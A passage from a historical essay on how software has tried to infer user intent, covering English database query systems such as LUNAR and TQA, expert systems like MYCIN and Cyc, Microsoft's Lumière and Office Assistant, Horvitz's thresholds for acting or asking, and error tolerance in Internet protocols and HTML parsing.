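The events overlap, since a user who typed an unknown word could replace it and still get an answer, and the count of completed queries includes those that found nothing in the database. TQA also prompted users to choose when it could not determine a word's meaning from context. "Area", for example, could mean the area of a parcel or of a floor.

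TQA's 65% and LUNAR's 78% measure different things. LUNAR's figure counts correct answers, while TQA's counts "completed" queries, meaning those for which the system searched the database and responded, whether or not it had understood the question.

Many of the "nothing in the database" responses were correct, because users had asked about people who owned no property or about addresses that did not exist. Others were misunderstandings, some of which arose because users copied the system's display. TQA stored "gas station" as a single unit and displayed it as `GAS_STATION`. Some users then typed it that way, or as "Gas Station", which TQA treated as a proper name. It searched for land owned by someone called Gas Station and found none, which looked to the user like an answer about gas stations. IBM changed the display so that anything users copied from it would work.

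The programmers made many such repairs during the year. When they reran the failed sentences on the version of May 1979, correcting spelling and choosing between meanings where needed, it handled a little over 60% of them. But the monthly results for 1978 show no clear improvement. The share of completed queries was 40% in January, 85% in April, 53% in September and 85% in October. Different people were asking different questions, which may have hidden any progress. Student interns used the system in the summer, sometimes just to play with it, and more of their sentences failed.

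The success rate is also hard to interpret because users sometimes telephoned the developers to ask how to phrase a question, and they avoided constructions they knew TQA could not handle, including personal pronouns and "each". Damerau did not make strong claims for the percentage. He gave more weight to conversations with users, who had been very positive, and concluded that office staff could get useful information from their files with almost no training.

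Use fell from 180 queries in March to 8 in December. Damerau attributes the drop to causes outside the system. Builders were at work in the office, and a new director had handed much of the planning to outside consultants, who could not easily reach the terminal. Slow responses may also have contributed a little. A typical query took about 10 seconds of computing but some three minutes in all, because more than 200 people were usually sharing the machine. Looking up a single fact in the printed volumes could be quicker.

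### The cost of each new database

LUNAR and TQA suggested that a system could answer questions in English if a skilled team prepared it for one particular database. To sell such systems widely, companies had to make that preparation cheap.

Woods thought he had shown that this was possible, because his team had adapted his earlier question-answering methods to moon rocks in six months. *Natural Language Interfaces to Databases* (Androutsopoulos, Ritchie and Thanisch, 1995) is less favourable. It accepts that parts of LUNAR's design were meant to be independent of the database, but says that the team used them in ways somewhat specific to the project, and that early systems of this kind were hard to move to other databases. Both may be right, because even if six months was quick for new research, it would be a long time for a company that only wanted to query its payroll.

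LADDER, a system of the late 1970s, shows why such systems were hard to adapt to new subjects. It could work with large databases and with different database software. Its users could ask for ships with a speed above 50 knots and then type just "30 knots" to repeat the search with the new figure. It did this partly with a semantic grammar, whose categories come from the subject matter. An ordinary grammar has rules about nouns and verbs that apply equally to ships and salaries. A semantic grammar may have a rule about ships and their speeds, which rules out many irrelevant readings but is no use for salaries. LADDER's developers therefore had to write a new grammar for each application, and researchers who wanted portable systems gradually gave up the method.

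INTELLECT, which Larry Harris's AI Corporation sold, was easier to move to a new database. *Building Usable Menu-Based Natural Language Interfaces To Databases* put the work at a day for a bare version and a month for a finished one, compared with weeks to years of a specialist's time for most other systems. Thompson, Ross and colleagues wrote the paper at Texas Instruments, which was planning a rival product, so they had an interest in making existing systems look expensive. Researchers also tried to remove the need for specialists. Database administrators could set up TEAM without knowing anything about language processing, and users could teach ASK words as they went along.

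In 1985 the consultancy Ovum predicted that by 1987 English would be a standard way to query a database. In 1995 Androutsopoulos and colleagues found that people still regarded such systems as experimental or exotic. One such system, INTELLECT, was still on sale, but IBM had withdrawn another, LanguageAccess, in 1992.

They thought the rival methods were a large part of the reason. When NASA approached Woods, the alternative to asking in English was asking a Fortran programmer. By 1995 databases commonly stored their data in simple tables, and users could search them with SQL or by filling in a form. Someone who wanted to know the manager of an employee named Thompson could type "Thompson" in one box and let the computer fill in the others. English still had an advantage for questions such as "Which department has no programmers?", which are awkward to put on a form. But for more common questions,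 filling in a form was quicker than typing a sentence and worked reliably.

### Not knowing which sentences will work

Users of English-language systems could not be sure that a sentence would work until they tried it. MASQUE, one of the systems in the 1995 review, could answer "What are the capitals of the countries bordering the Baltic and bordering Sweden?" It failed if the user left out the second "bordering", which an ordinary English speaker would not expect to matter.

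This brittleness, which also troubled expert systems built from handwritten rules, could also discourage users from asking questions the system could answer. Thompson and colleagues describe their co-author Harry Tennant's evaluation of PLANES, a system for questioning aircraft records. Users attended a training session on what PLANES could do, but it then failed on about a third of even their simple queries. They concluded that harder queries were hopeless and stopped asking them, although PLANES could have handled many of them.

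Users also could not tell why a question had failed. If a database has no salary data, rewording a question about salaries will not help. If it has the data but the grammar does not cover the user's phrasing, another wording may work. The user sees only a rejected question in either case, and may give up too early or keep trying for too long.

Woods thought that in a narrow subject designers could overcome this by extending the system each time it failed, until it understood nearly everything people asked. Thompson and colleagues thought this practice made matters worse, because adding one failed sentence without adding similar ones makes the coverage patchy and even harder for users to predict. The White Plains figures fit either view, since the repairs fixed most of the failed sentences but the monthly results showed no visible trend. Woods's method seems more likely to work where a small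 group keeps asking similar questions than in a product for the general public.

The database researcher E. F. Codd tried another approach in a system called Rendezvous, which restated a doubtful question and asked the user to confirm the restatement. But according to Thompson and colleagues, users had trouble comparing the restatement with their original question.

Texas Instruments' solution, NLMENU, replaced free typing with menus. The user built a sentence by picking words and phrases, and after each choice the parser determined what could legally come next and offered only that. A user might pick "Find", then "the average weight of parts", then "whose part color is", and then see a list of colours. Users could therefore enter only sentences that the system could process, and they could see its limits by reading the menus.

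The method also took less preparation. A system that accepts typed English needs rules for the many ways people might phrase a request, but NLMENU needed only one acceptable phrasing, so it could generate most of its grammar from the database's description of its tables. In the simplest case, a user created a new interface by choosing the tables it should cover.

Some queries were still ambiguous. If a user asked for courses that were prerequisites of computer science courses "and whose course credits is 3", the last condition could apply to either set of courses. NLMENU showed both readings, using indentation and numbering to distinguish them, and let the user choose. For sentences that mixed "and" with "or", the designers used a fixed order of priority, as programming languages do, because they found no reliable way to tell what an English speaker meant. They reported an experiment in which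 people learned the rule easily.

NLMENU's sentences read as English but behaved much like a formal language. The researchers also offered a version that guided users through SQL in the same way, which suggests that the menus did more than the English to prevent errors. As evidence that the English version was easy to use, they cited demonstrations in which newcomers composed interesting queries. Users knew what would work, but they had to build their questions from the phrases in the menus.

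### Language models that write SQL

Large language models have removed much of the handwritten preparation, and nobody has to write a grammar for each new database. Given a question and a description of a database's tables, a model can write the SQL query itself, a task called text-to-SQL. It has learned both English and SQL from examples, and instruction tuning has made it better at following ordinary requests. Leaving out a second "bordering" is unlikely to matter. The model still needs some way to learn that `TYPEAS` means high-alkali rocks.

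Users therefore have less need to learn which sentences will work, but they may find mistakes harder to notice. When LUNAR could not parse a question, the geologist knew that it had failed. A language model that misreads a question can still write a valid query that returns a plausible number. TQA's search for an owner called Gas Station was an early error of this kind. A user who cannot read SQL has no easy way to check the query. The review *NLI4DB* (2025) cites several methods for explaining queries or their results in English. These explanations may run into the same difficulty as Rendezvous, since users must still notice where the explanation differs from what they meant.

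Researchers commonly test a model by running its query and a reference query approved by a person, then comparing the results. The benchmark BIRD uses large databases with untidy values, and gives the model notes on outside knowledge it may need, such as what a code stands for. Spider 2.0 is closer to the work of a company's data analysts. Its databases often have more than a thousand columns, and some of its problems need queries over a hundred lines long.

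In both benchmarks, an answer can differ from the reference without being wrong. Suppose a test included the question about aluminum in high-alkali rocks, and the reference query gave every rock equal weight. A model that pooled all the measurements, as LUNAR did, would get a different number and fail, although the question allows either reading. Rewording the question or accepting both answers would make the test fair. If the reference itself were wrong, because its writer had used the code for breccias by mistake, a model that chose the right rocks would fail and one that made the same mistake would pass.

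## Expert systems and Microsoft's Office Assistant: modelling the user's goal

LUNAR's rules covered only English and the layout of a database, so they took no account of why a geologist wanted the average aluminum content of some rocks. To infer the goal behind a request, a computer also needs knowledge of the subject and of what people are usually trying to do. In the 1970s researchers were writing professional knowledge for narrow tasks into programs called expert systems. Others later applied similar methods to users of ordinary software.

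An expert system has a knowledge base of facts and if-then rules written by people, and an inference engine that applies them to each case. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes this design using MYCIN as an example, a program developed at Stanford University to advise doctors on antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis.

### How MYCIN chose an antibiotic

Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* gives one of MYCIN's rules in both Lisp and English. Under this rule, if an organism was gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and anaerobic (growing without oxygen), MYCIN concluded with a certainty of 0.6 that it was *Bacteroides*. MYCIN's certainty factors ran from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). If the doctor was sure of the first two findings but gave the third a certainty of only 0.8, MYCIN multiplied 0.6 by the lowest of the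 three certainties, which reduced the certainty of its conclusion to 0.48.

The inference engine worked backwards. To identify an organism, it collected every rule that could draw a conclusion about identity and checked each rule's conditions. If it lacked a fact it needed, it looked for other rules that could establish it, and if none could, it asked the doctor. A consultation took 50 or 60 questions. A doctor who wondered why a question mattered could type `WHY`, and MYCIN would display the rule it was trying to apply.

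Because MYCIN asked the questions and doctors replied with single words or stock phrases, it avoided most of LUNAR's difficulties with English. When a doctor typed `BLOD` as the source of a sample, MYCIN printed `= BLOOD` and continued, much as DWIM did in Interlisp, the system in which MYCIN ran. MYCIN also did not need to work out what the doctor wanted, because its designers had fixed the goal in advance.

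Within that goal, MYCIN gave good advice. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared ten prescriptions for each of ten difficult meningitis cases. One came from MYCIN, one was the treatment the patient had actually received, and the others came from seven Stanford physicians and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions rated the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that a computer was involved. They rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for Stanford's five faculty specialists and 30% for the student. Ten cases is a small sample, and the specialists often disagreed with one another, but the result suggests that a program with about 500 handwritten rules could match experts on a well-chosen problem.

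However, doctors never used MYCIN routinely. The team planned to test it on hospital wards but stopped developing its medical knowledge in 1978 without doing so. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the team's book, attributes this to the cost of computers that could run Interlisp, the narrow range of diseases covered and the amount of typing. A doctor could describe a case to a colleague by telephone faster than they could answer 50 questions, and MYCIN did not let them give the important facts first.

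### The cholera patient

In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, John McCarthy (1984), the inventor of Lisp, argued that such programs were brittle because they also lacked something more basic, common sense. He noted that they usually did not recognise their own limits.

His example was a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. MYCIN recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of cholera long before the two weeks were up. Cholera causes severe fluid loss, and somebody has to replace the fluid while the antibiotic works.

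MYCIN correctly linked the bacterium to the drug, but it failed because it did not represent what else was happening to the patient. Its rules could refer to bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not to illness or death. They matched a treatment to the doctor's answers without predicting what the treatment would do. The doctors who supplied the rules had considered the effects of treatment, but the rules recorded only their conclusions.

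Adding a rule about fluids would fix this case, but McCarthy doubted that if-then rules could represent common sense in general, because each rule states a fact for one use. People know, for instance, that colliding objects often make a noise. They can use this fact to make a noise, to avoid making one, to explain one, or to predict that a dog will bark when an intruder steps on gravel. In a system like MYCIN, programmers would need to anticipate each use.

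McCarthy also told MYCIN that a sample from a male patient was amniotic fluid, the fluid that surrounds a fetus, and the program accepted it. *Major Lessons from This Work* calls this test malicious, but reports that people without medical training had come across similar faults through ignorance.

These examples are consistent with the evaluation by Yu and colleagues, because cholera is neither a blood infection nor meningitis and McCarthy had therefore taken MYCIN outside its subject. He accepted that it worked reasonably well for users who had common sense and understood its limits, and he expected a doctor to know that the fluid loss needed treatment. But MYCIN did not indicate that cholera was outside its subject. When a user entered a bacterium missing from its lists, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease, it returned "unrecognized response". Cholera was more dangerous because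 MYCIN had just enough information about it to produce an answer.

### Cyc's attempt to write down common sense

In 1984 Douglas Lenat and Mary Shepherd started Cyc, a project to supply the missing knowledge directly by writing down in formal logic what people take for granted. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) aimed to make programs less brittle and reduce the labour of building them. They hoped that a program faced with something unexpected could fall back on general knowledge or reason by analogy.

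*Common Sense Reasoning*, a later paper on Cyc, gives examples of the facts involved, such as "Water makes things wet" and "Inanimate objects don't get diseases". The second would keep a program for diagnosing skin diseases from examining a rusty car. Lenat expected that once people had entered enough facts by hand, Cyc would learn more by reading, starting in the mid-1990s. In another article titled *CYC*, Lenat (1995) recalled that he and Shepherd knew they had "little chance of success" but saw no alternative.

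By then the project had taken about 100 person-years and produced about a million handwritten axioms, according to the article's abstract. Work continued for decades, and MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that its developers considered Cyc ready for commercial use. Tsai (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, quotes an essay by Yuxi Liu that puts the total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Liu concluded that Cyc had failed because the breakthrough Lenat repeatedly predicted never came.

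Others have been kinder. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) called Cyc "a magnificent experiment", though he had never managed to use it. *A Community driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) leaves open whether AI needs a resource of this kind. But Cyc did not reach the stage Lenat had planned for the mid-1990s, when reading would replace most of the manual entry of facts. A program based on Cyc could therefore recognise a mistake like Gravier's only if someone had already entered the relevant facts.

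### Giving advice about Unix

A narrower subject needs fewer such facts. In the 1980s Robert Wilensky and his colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built the UNIX Consultant, which answered typed English questions about the Unix operating system. Like LUNAR, it relied on handwritten knowledge of English and its subject, but its programmers also wrote rules about the people asking. Someone who types "Do you know how to print a file?" wants instructions, so "yes" would be a useless answer. The UNIX Consultant was designed to identify the goal behind a question before planning a reply. It also estimated the user's experience so that it could explain more to a beginner than to an expert.

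A good consultant must also consider goals that the user does not mention. Suppose someone asks how to free some disk space. The command `rm *` would do it by deleting every file in the current directory, but the user also wants to keep their work and would hardly think to say so. In a hand-coded system, a programmer has to include that goal among the things users want. The UNIX Consultant gave its answers as text, so the user could at least reconsider before typing the command.

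### Watching people use a spreadsheet

People using a spreadsheet often need help without asking for it. In 1993 Microsoft Research began the Lumière project to infer what users needed from their actions and any questions they typed. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes the work, which focused on a prototype for Excel.

The researchers first tested whether people could work out a user's goal. Volunteers of varying skill worked on spreadsheet tasks and were told that an experimental help system would follow their activity and sometimes offer advice. The advice actually came from Excel experts in another room, who could see the volunteer's screen but had not been told what the tasks were.

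The experts could often identify what a volunteer was trying to do, but they found it difficult and were usually unsure, and sometimes they understood only after a period of confusion. Bad advice was harmful because volunteers took it seriously, even though they knew the system was experimental. They would try the feature the expert had mentioned, and the expert would take this as confirmation of the guess and give more advice of the same kind. With practice, the experts became more cautious, offering advice less readily and breaking it into small steps. They also began with phrases such as "if you are trying to do x", which let the volunteer reject the guess.

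The researchers also learned from the studies what evidence to use. Opening one menu after another suggested that a user was searching for something, and a sudden pause suggested that the user was thinking. Undoing an action, or closing a dialog box without using it, suggested an unwanted result. The researchers also noted which objects or passages held a user's attention, and when someone did a task the long way instead of using a shortcut. The document's contents offered further clues, but the team largely left these aside at first because using them would have required detailed common-sense knowledge. This allowed the team to avoid part of Cyc's problem.

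### From pauses and menus to a probability

None of these clues is conclusive. A user may pause because they are stuck or because the telephone has rung. Lumière combined the clues in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which uncertain quantities influence which others. In one part of the network, a difficult task made a user more likely to need help, while expertise made it less likely. Needing help made pauses and searches through menus more likely. A separate arrow ran from distraction to pauses, so the network allowed for pauses by users who did not need help.

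The program can work back along the arrows from the user's actions to their probable cause. Suppose, with invented numbers and ignoring the other influences, that 10% of users want help at a given moment. Of those who do, 60% pause and 60% search several menus. Of those who don't, 20% pause and 10% search several menus. If the two signs are otherwise independent, then out of 1,000 users, 36 want help and show both signs (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6), while 18 show both signs but don't want help (1,000 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1). The probability that a user who shows both signs wants help is 36 out of 54, or about 67%, compared with at most 40% for a user known to show only one particular sign, with the other unobserved.

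For the Excel prototype, experts supplied the probabilities for a network covering about 40 kinds of problem. They also specified how quickly each clue should lose its weight, since an action from ten minutes ago is weak evidence of what someone wants now. Excel did not normally report its users' actions in a usable form, so its developers made a special version that did. The researchers wrote a small language for turning mouse movements and keystrokes into events such as "menu surfing". If the user typed a question, the prototype searched it for about 600 terms and combined the results with evidence from the user's actions.

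The prototype estimated what kind of help the user needed and, separately, the probability that they wanted help at that moment. Users could set how high this probability had to be before the program offered help unasked. In one example, a user searched several menus, selected the whole spreadsheet and paused, and a small window appeared with suggestions. If the user ignored it, the window displayed a brief apology and closed. The program did not repeat the offer until the likely help topics had changed.

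Horvitz and colleagues don't report how often the prototype guessed correctly, so readers can't compare its accuracy with that of the experts in the other room.

### What reached Office 97

In January 1997, Microsoft released the Office Assistant, which was based on this research, as part of Office 97. It still used Bayesian inference about the user's goals, but covered up to thousands of problems in each Office program, up from 40 in the research. It also took account of the current document and view.

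The Office Assistant's models were shallower so that it could cover so many goals. It kept no lasting record of what a user had learned and did not estimate their skill. It used only a few simple, recent actions rather than patterns over time. When the user typed a question, it did not use their actions at all, so it interpreted the same words the same way whatever the user had just been doing.

The Office team also left out Lumière's method of deciding when to interrupt, and showed the Bayesian results only when a user asked for help. The team gave the Assistant an animated character instead of the prototype's plain window. The default character was a paper clip with eyes, which people came to call Clippy.

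Many users found the character distracting and patronising. They particularly remembered it appearing when they began a letter in Word, to say that they seemed to be writing one and offer help. Since Office 97 did not use Lumière's estimate of whether someone wanted assistance, these unrequested offers must have depended on something simpler. Users who had written many letters without help could receive the same offer as beginners.

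Microsoft turned the Assistant off by default in Office XP, released in 2001, and made fun of the paper clip in its advertising. It removed the Assistant from Office 2007.

The parts of Lumière that Microsoft didn't ship, especially the adjustable threshold and the record of the user's skill, do address the complaints. With them, the assistant might have interrupted less often and still been unwelcome, because even human experts watching the whole screen had distracted people with wrong guesses.

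### When a guess is good enough to act on

Lumière's users set their own threshold for interruptions, but Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, showed how to calculate one. He was responding to a debate between Ben Shneiderman, who favoured tools that users control directly, and Pattie Maes, who favoured software agents that act for them. Horvitz wanted to combine the two, which requires a program to have a way to decide when to act and when to leave the user alone.

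His test system, LookOut, worked with Microsoft's email program, Outlook. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to consult their calendar or arrange a meeting. It had learned this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. If it acted, it looked for a date and time in the message, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to check.

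There are four possible outcomes, because the user either has the goal or doesn't, and the program either acts or doesn't. Each has a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. Here is an invented set for opening the calendar:

| | User wants to schedule | User does not |
|---|---:|---:|
| Program acts | 1 | 0 |
| Program does nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

Missed help scores 0.4 because the user can still open the calendar by hand. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants to schedule. The expected utility of each choice is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by how likely they are:

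acting = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

doing nothing = *p* × 0.4 + (1 − *p*) × 1 = 1 − 0.6*p*

The two are equal when *p* = 1 − 0.6*p*, which gives *p* = 1 ÷ 1.6, or 0.625. The program should act when *p* is above this threshold and do nothing when it is below.

The same steps work for any four utilities. Call the advantage of acting when the user has the goal the benefit (here 1 − 0.4 = 0.6), and the disadvantage of acting when they don't the cost (here 1 − 0 = 1). The choices are equally good when *p* × benefit = (1 − *p*) × cost, so:

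threshold = cost ÷ (cost + benefit)

If the program would send a meeting invitation to the whole department instead of opening a calendar, a mistake would be much worse than an unwanted window. If a wrong invitation has a utility of −4 and the other values stay the same, the loss from acting wrongly rises to 5, and the threshold becomes 5 ÷ 5.6, or about 0.89. Horvitz put utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, but rescaling these numbers would not change the threshold. A program that was 67% sure of the user's goal should therefore open the calendar but not send the invitation.

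The formula also shows what follows from the argument that DWIM's wrong corrections did no harm. If that were true, the threshold would be zero, and DWIM should have acted on any guess with a chance of being right. An undo command reduces the harm and so lowers the threshold, but for an irreversible deletion the threshold may be close to 1.

The utilities also vary with the user's situation. Horvitz noted that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold. The threshold is lower for a user in a hurry, who loses more when help doesn't appear.

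### Adding the option of asking

A program can also ask the user. The question interrupts them, but it avoids the worst result of a wrong guess. In the calendar example, if the interruption lowers utility by 0.1, asking has a utility of 0.9 whether or not the user wants to schedule. Doing nothing has a utility of 1 − 0.6*p*, which falls below 0.9 once *p* passes about 0.17. Acting has a utility of *p*, so it is better than asking only when *p* is above 0.9. The program now has two thresholds instead of one, and it should ask when *p* is between them.

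For the invitation, the lower threshold is still 0.17, but the upper one rises to 0.98, so the program should nearly always ask before sending. If the user were busy and the harm from a question were 0.4, asking would never be best for the calendar, but it would still be best for the invitation between about 0.67 and 0.92. A program therefore shouldn't always ask when unsure, because some wrong guesses do less harm than the question would.

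Horvitz designed LookOut so that its questions and mistakes would cause users little trouble. If it could not find a definite time in a message, it displayed the relevant week and left the rest to the user. In studies of several users, people spent longer on long messages before they were ready to schedule anything, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with those messages. If a user did not answer a question, LookOut apologised and withdrew. DWIM usually treated silence as a yes, but LookOut's users were more likely to be silent because they were reading their email.

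The quality of the calculation depends on the numbers put into it. LookOut came with default utilities, but users could change these and set the two thresholds directly. It also continued to learn from which messages led a user to open the calendar. However, it considered only one goal, which its designers had chosen and written a procedure to carry out. A program given a request in ordinary English must first work out which goals are possible, and the formula cannot do this because it only evaluates goals that have already been listed.

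## Web browsers and the robustness principle: accepting malformed input

DWIM and LookOut each served one person, who could answer a question or undo a wrong guess. Programs on a network receive malformed input from other programs, usually with nobody at the other end to ask. The Internet's designers had to decide what a program should do with a message that broke the rules.

Their answer became known as the robustness principle, or Postel's law, after Jon Postel, who edited the early Internet specifications. It appears in two specifications from January 1980, both part of a numbered series called RFCs ("requests for comments"). The RFC Editor's *DoD standard Internet Protocol* (1980) covers IP, which carries packets of data between computers. Under this specification, software should send well-formed packets but accept any packet it can interpret, and "not object to technical errors where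 the meaning is still clear". The RFC Editor's *DoD standard Transmission Control Protocol* (1980) covers TCP, which uses those packets to deliver a reliable stream of data. It contains the better-known wording: "be conservative in what you do, be liberal in what you accept from others".

The IP version of the principle is narrower than the TCP version because it lets a receiver overlook an error only if the meaning is clear. DWIM's spelling corrector had a similar limit, and made no correction when two words matched equally well.

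RFC 1122, published by the Internet standards body IETF (1989), explains the principle at more length. It says programmers should prepare for every conceivable error, because a packet will eventually arrive with it, and should assume that the network is full of malevolent senders. If a specification defines four error codes, a program must not break when it receives a fifth. When sending, programmers should avoid legal but obscure features, since the receiving software may handle them badly.

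Most of this advice is about handling strange input without failing, which does not require a program to guess what the input means. Some later interpretations of the principle went further and applied DWIM to network messages. *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413; Thomson and Schinazi, 2023) mentions interpretations under which a receiver should process a faulty message according to "the inferred intent of the sender".

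### Why tolerance helped

The programmers at either end of a connection often implemented the same specification separately, and a specification written in English can be read in more than one way. *The Robustness Principle Reconsidered* (Allman, 2011) gives a hypothetical example in which a packet has a field, X, that holds a value when the sender has chosen option A. The specification doesn't say what X should contain otherwise. One programmer might set it to zero, while another might leave whatever was already in memory. A receiver that ignores X when option A is off can work with both senders, but one that requires zero will reject the second sender's packets, even though they break no stated rule.

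This tolerance also makes protocols easier to extend. Suppose version 2 adds an option B that uses the same field, X. Older receivers can't offer the new feature, but they will keep working if they ignore X when option A is off. If they instead required X to be zero, people would have to replace them before anyone could safely use option B.

Programmers could also settle ambiguities by meeting. Allman, who wrote the mail program Sendmail, describes the first InterOp conference, where engineers from competing companies spent 11 days connecting their versions of a file-sharing system called NFS and arguing over the specification late into the night. By the end, most versions worked with all the others, and the engineers had also improved the standard. But this worked because the group was small and everyone was in the room.

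### How a fault becomes permanent

Suppose the specification reserves another field, Y, for future use and tells senders to set it to zero. One programmer forgets, so their program sends leftover data in Y. Every receiver ignores the field, so the programmer never learns of the mistake. Years later, the protocol's designers want to use Y in version 3 and discover that the program, now popular, has been filling it with garbage. According to Allman, companies have also deliberately used reserved fields for their own purposes in "innumerable cases".

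On a network, a receiver that correctly guesses the intended meaning of a malformed message can still do harm, because it repairs only its own copy and the sender will make the same mistake in the next message. DWIM repaired the program itself, so the mistake did not come back.

Allman's own program, Sendmail, repaired incomplete addresses. Some mail software put only a name such as `alice` in the "From" line, without the domain name that identifies the organisation. Sendmail added the local domain name, which was usually right inside a company but caused errors in hosted environments, presumably because one server there handles mail for many organisations. The repair also gave developers of the faulty software little reason to fix it. Some critics thought Sendmail should have accepted the incomplete address and passed it on unchanged.

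Thomson and Schinazi argue that widely used protocols tend to settle into one of two stable states. If most existing programs reject faulty messages, a new program that sends them fails immediately and its programmer has to fix it. If most programs accept the faults, the new program works. Any receiver written after that must accept the same faults, because users will expect it to work with everything already on the network. Programmers call this "bug-for-bug compatibility".

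Senders may also have to work around faults in receivers. In TLS, which encrypts web traffic, a program opening a connection can list optional extensions in any order. Some widely used servers ended the connection if the last extension was empty, so client developers had to avoid putting an empty one last.

The IETF had noticed part of this problem in 1989. Administrators sometimes had to misconfigure correct systems to work with faulty ones, but the IETF still urged companies to ship software whose default settings followed the standard. It also recommended that programs log strange messages. It expected the problem to go away as people retired the faulty systems, which could happen only if new systems did not copy their faults.

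### Browsers that repaired pages differently

HTML, the language of web pages, had the same problem on a much larger scale. Authors mark up text with tags such as `<b>`, which begins bold text, and `</b>`, which ends it. A browser's parser turns the page into a tree of nested elements. Style sheets and scripts work on this tree, so browsers that build different trees from the same page may display or run it differently.

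Browsers had to deal with bad HTML almost from the start. W3C's *Tolerating broken HTML writers* (1992) lists programs known to read or write the language, with the warning "They all have bugs". Many page authors judged their work by whether it looked right in a browser. According to the blog post *On Broken HTML*, people had tested their pages in Netscape when Internet Explorer was new, so Microsoft had to copy some of Netscape's assumptions. Developers of other browsers later had to copy the assumptions of whichever browser was dominant. No document listed how that browser repaired bad HTML, so they had to feed it broken pages and see what it did.

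Consider `<b>1<i>2</b>3</i>`, where `<i>` begins italics. The bold and italic elements overlap, which a tree cannot represent. There are at least three ways to repair this:

- The browser could end the italics along with the bold and ignore the later `</i>`, so that the 3 is plain.
- It could ignore `</b>` because the italic element inside it is still open. The 3 is then bold and italic, and everything after it on the page is bold.
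- It could end the bold and continue the italics, so that the 3 is only italic.

A person reading the tags would probably choose the last. But Hickson (2004), who later edited the HTML5 specification, discussed a nearly identical example and pointed out that no specification defined the result. He thought the main problem with such pages was their ambiguity rather than their invalidity.

Browsers handled malformed HTML differently. Hickson had compared how Mozilla, Opera and Internet Explorer treated badly nested tags, and Willison noted in *Different browsers different DOMs* (2002) that Internet Explorer even built a malformed tree for the malformed page. In *Tag Soup* (2006), Hickson discussed another case of overlapping tags, which Safari repaired differently from the other three.

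In the 2004 exchange, a correspondent suggested solving the problem with a simple general rule, such as giving opening tags priority over closing ones. Hickson agreed that HTML should have had such a rule from the beginning. But by 2004, he wrote, billions of pages depended on exactly how Internet Explorer handled each possible error, which made it almost impossible to specify an algorithm.

### Stopping at the first error

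XML, a general format for structured documents, took the opposite approach. An XML program that finds a syntax error must halt normal processing, according to the *Introduction* to a book on HTML parsers. XHTML 1.0 offered the features of HTML 4.01 in XML form, so in principle a single unclosed tag could stop a browser from displaying the page normally.

In practice, browsers treated most XHTML pages as ordinary HTML and made their usual repairs. Earlier, around 2000, the developers of Gecko, the engine behind Netscape 6, had tried enforcing stricter rules on pages that declared certain document types. This broke existing pages, so they removed the strict mode two months after turning it on in a beta version.

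When XHTML arrived, browsers already routinely accepted malformed pages, the kind of tolerance that Thomson and Schinazi describe. A browser that enforced the rules would have shown errors on pages that its rivals displayed, and people would have blamed the browser. XHTML's failure is therefore weak evidence on whether strict rules could have worked in 1992, when there were few pages to break.

### HTML5 writes down the repairs

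The designers of HTML5 accepted that web authors would keep making mistakes and specified how browsers should handle them. The first draft of the parsing rules appeared in February 2006. Graham (2008) said that the designers had modelled the rules closely on existing browser behaviour, in reply to a programmer who suspected they had simply chosen a neat algorithm. But browsers differed in their details, so the rules could not match them all. According to SuikaWiki's *HTML5 parser*, the rules matched no browser exactly, and all the major browser makers had to rewrite their parsers.

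The current rules are in WHATWG's *Parsing HTML documents*, part of the HTML standard that browser makers now follow. They define a result for any page, whether or not its HTML is correct. To deal with overlapping tags, the parser keeps a stack of the elements that are open and a separate list of formatting, such as bold and italics, that the author has started and not yet ended. It processes `<b>1<i>2</b>3</i>` as follows:

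| Input | What the parser does |
|---|---|
| `<b>` | Opens a bold element and adds it to the stack and the list |
| `1` | Puts the text in the bold element |
| `<i>` | Opens an italic element inside the bold one and adds it to the stack and the list |
| `2` | Puts the text in the italic element |
| `</b>` | Closes both elements, but removes only the bold one from the list |
| `3` | Finds italics on the list but no open italic element, so opens a new one for the text |
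| `</i>` | Closes the new element and removes italics from the list |

Every browser that follows the rules therefore builds the same tree:

```
body
├── b
│   ├── "1"
│   └── i
│       └── "2"
└── i
    └── "3"
```

This is the tree it would have built if the author had correctly written `<b>1<i>2</i></b><i>3</i>`. The 3 is italic but not bold, as a person would probably have guessed.

Other repairs are harder to explain as guesses about the author's intention. WHATWG calls the rules for tables "especially strange" and attributes this to historical reasons. Given `<table><b><tr><td>aaa</td></tr>bbb</table>ccc`, the parser leaves `aaa` in its cell without making it bold. It moves `bbb` in front of the table, although the author typed it after the cell, and makes both `bbb` and `ccc` bold.

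The standard allows a browser to stop at an error instead of repairing it, but no browser does, according to *The HTML parser*, another chapter of the same book. Conformance checkers, which authors can use to test their pages, must report errors. Readers can therefore use a faulty page, and its author can find the fault by running a checker. Before HTML5, checkers were less helpful because they followed formal rules that browsers had never really adopted, so a checker could find one structure in a page while browsers built another. WHATWG says this confusion "wasted decades of productivity".

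### When two programs read the same message

Disagreements between parsers can also be dangerous. Suppose a website filters scripts out of readers' comments before other people's browsers display them. If the filter and the browser repair broken markup differently, an attacker can write a comment in which the filter finds only text but the browser finds a script. This can happen even if both repairs are reasonable guesses.

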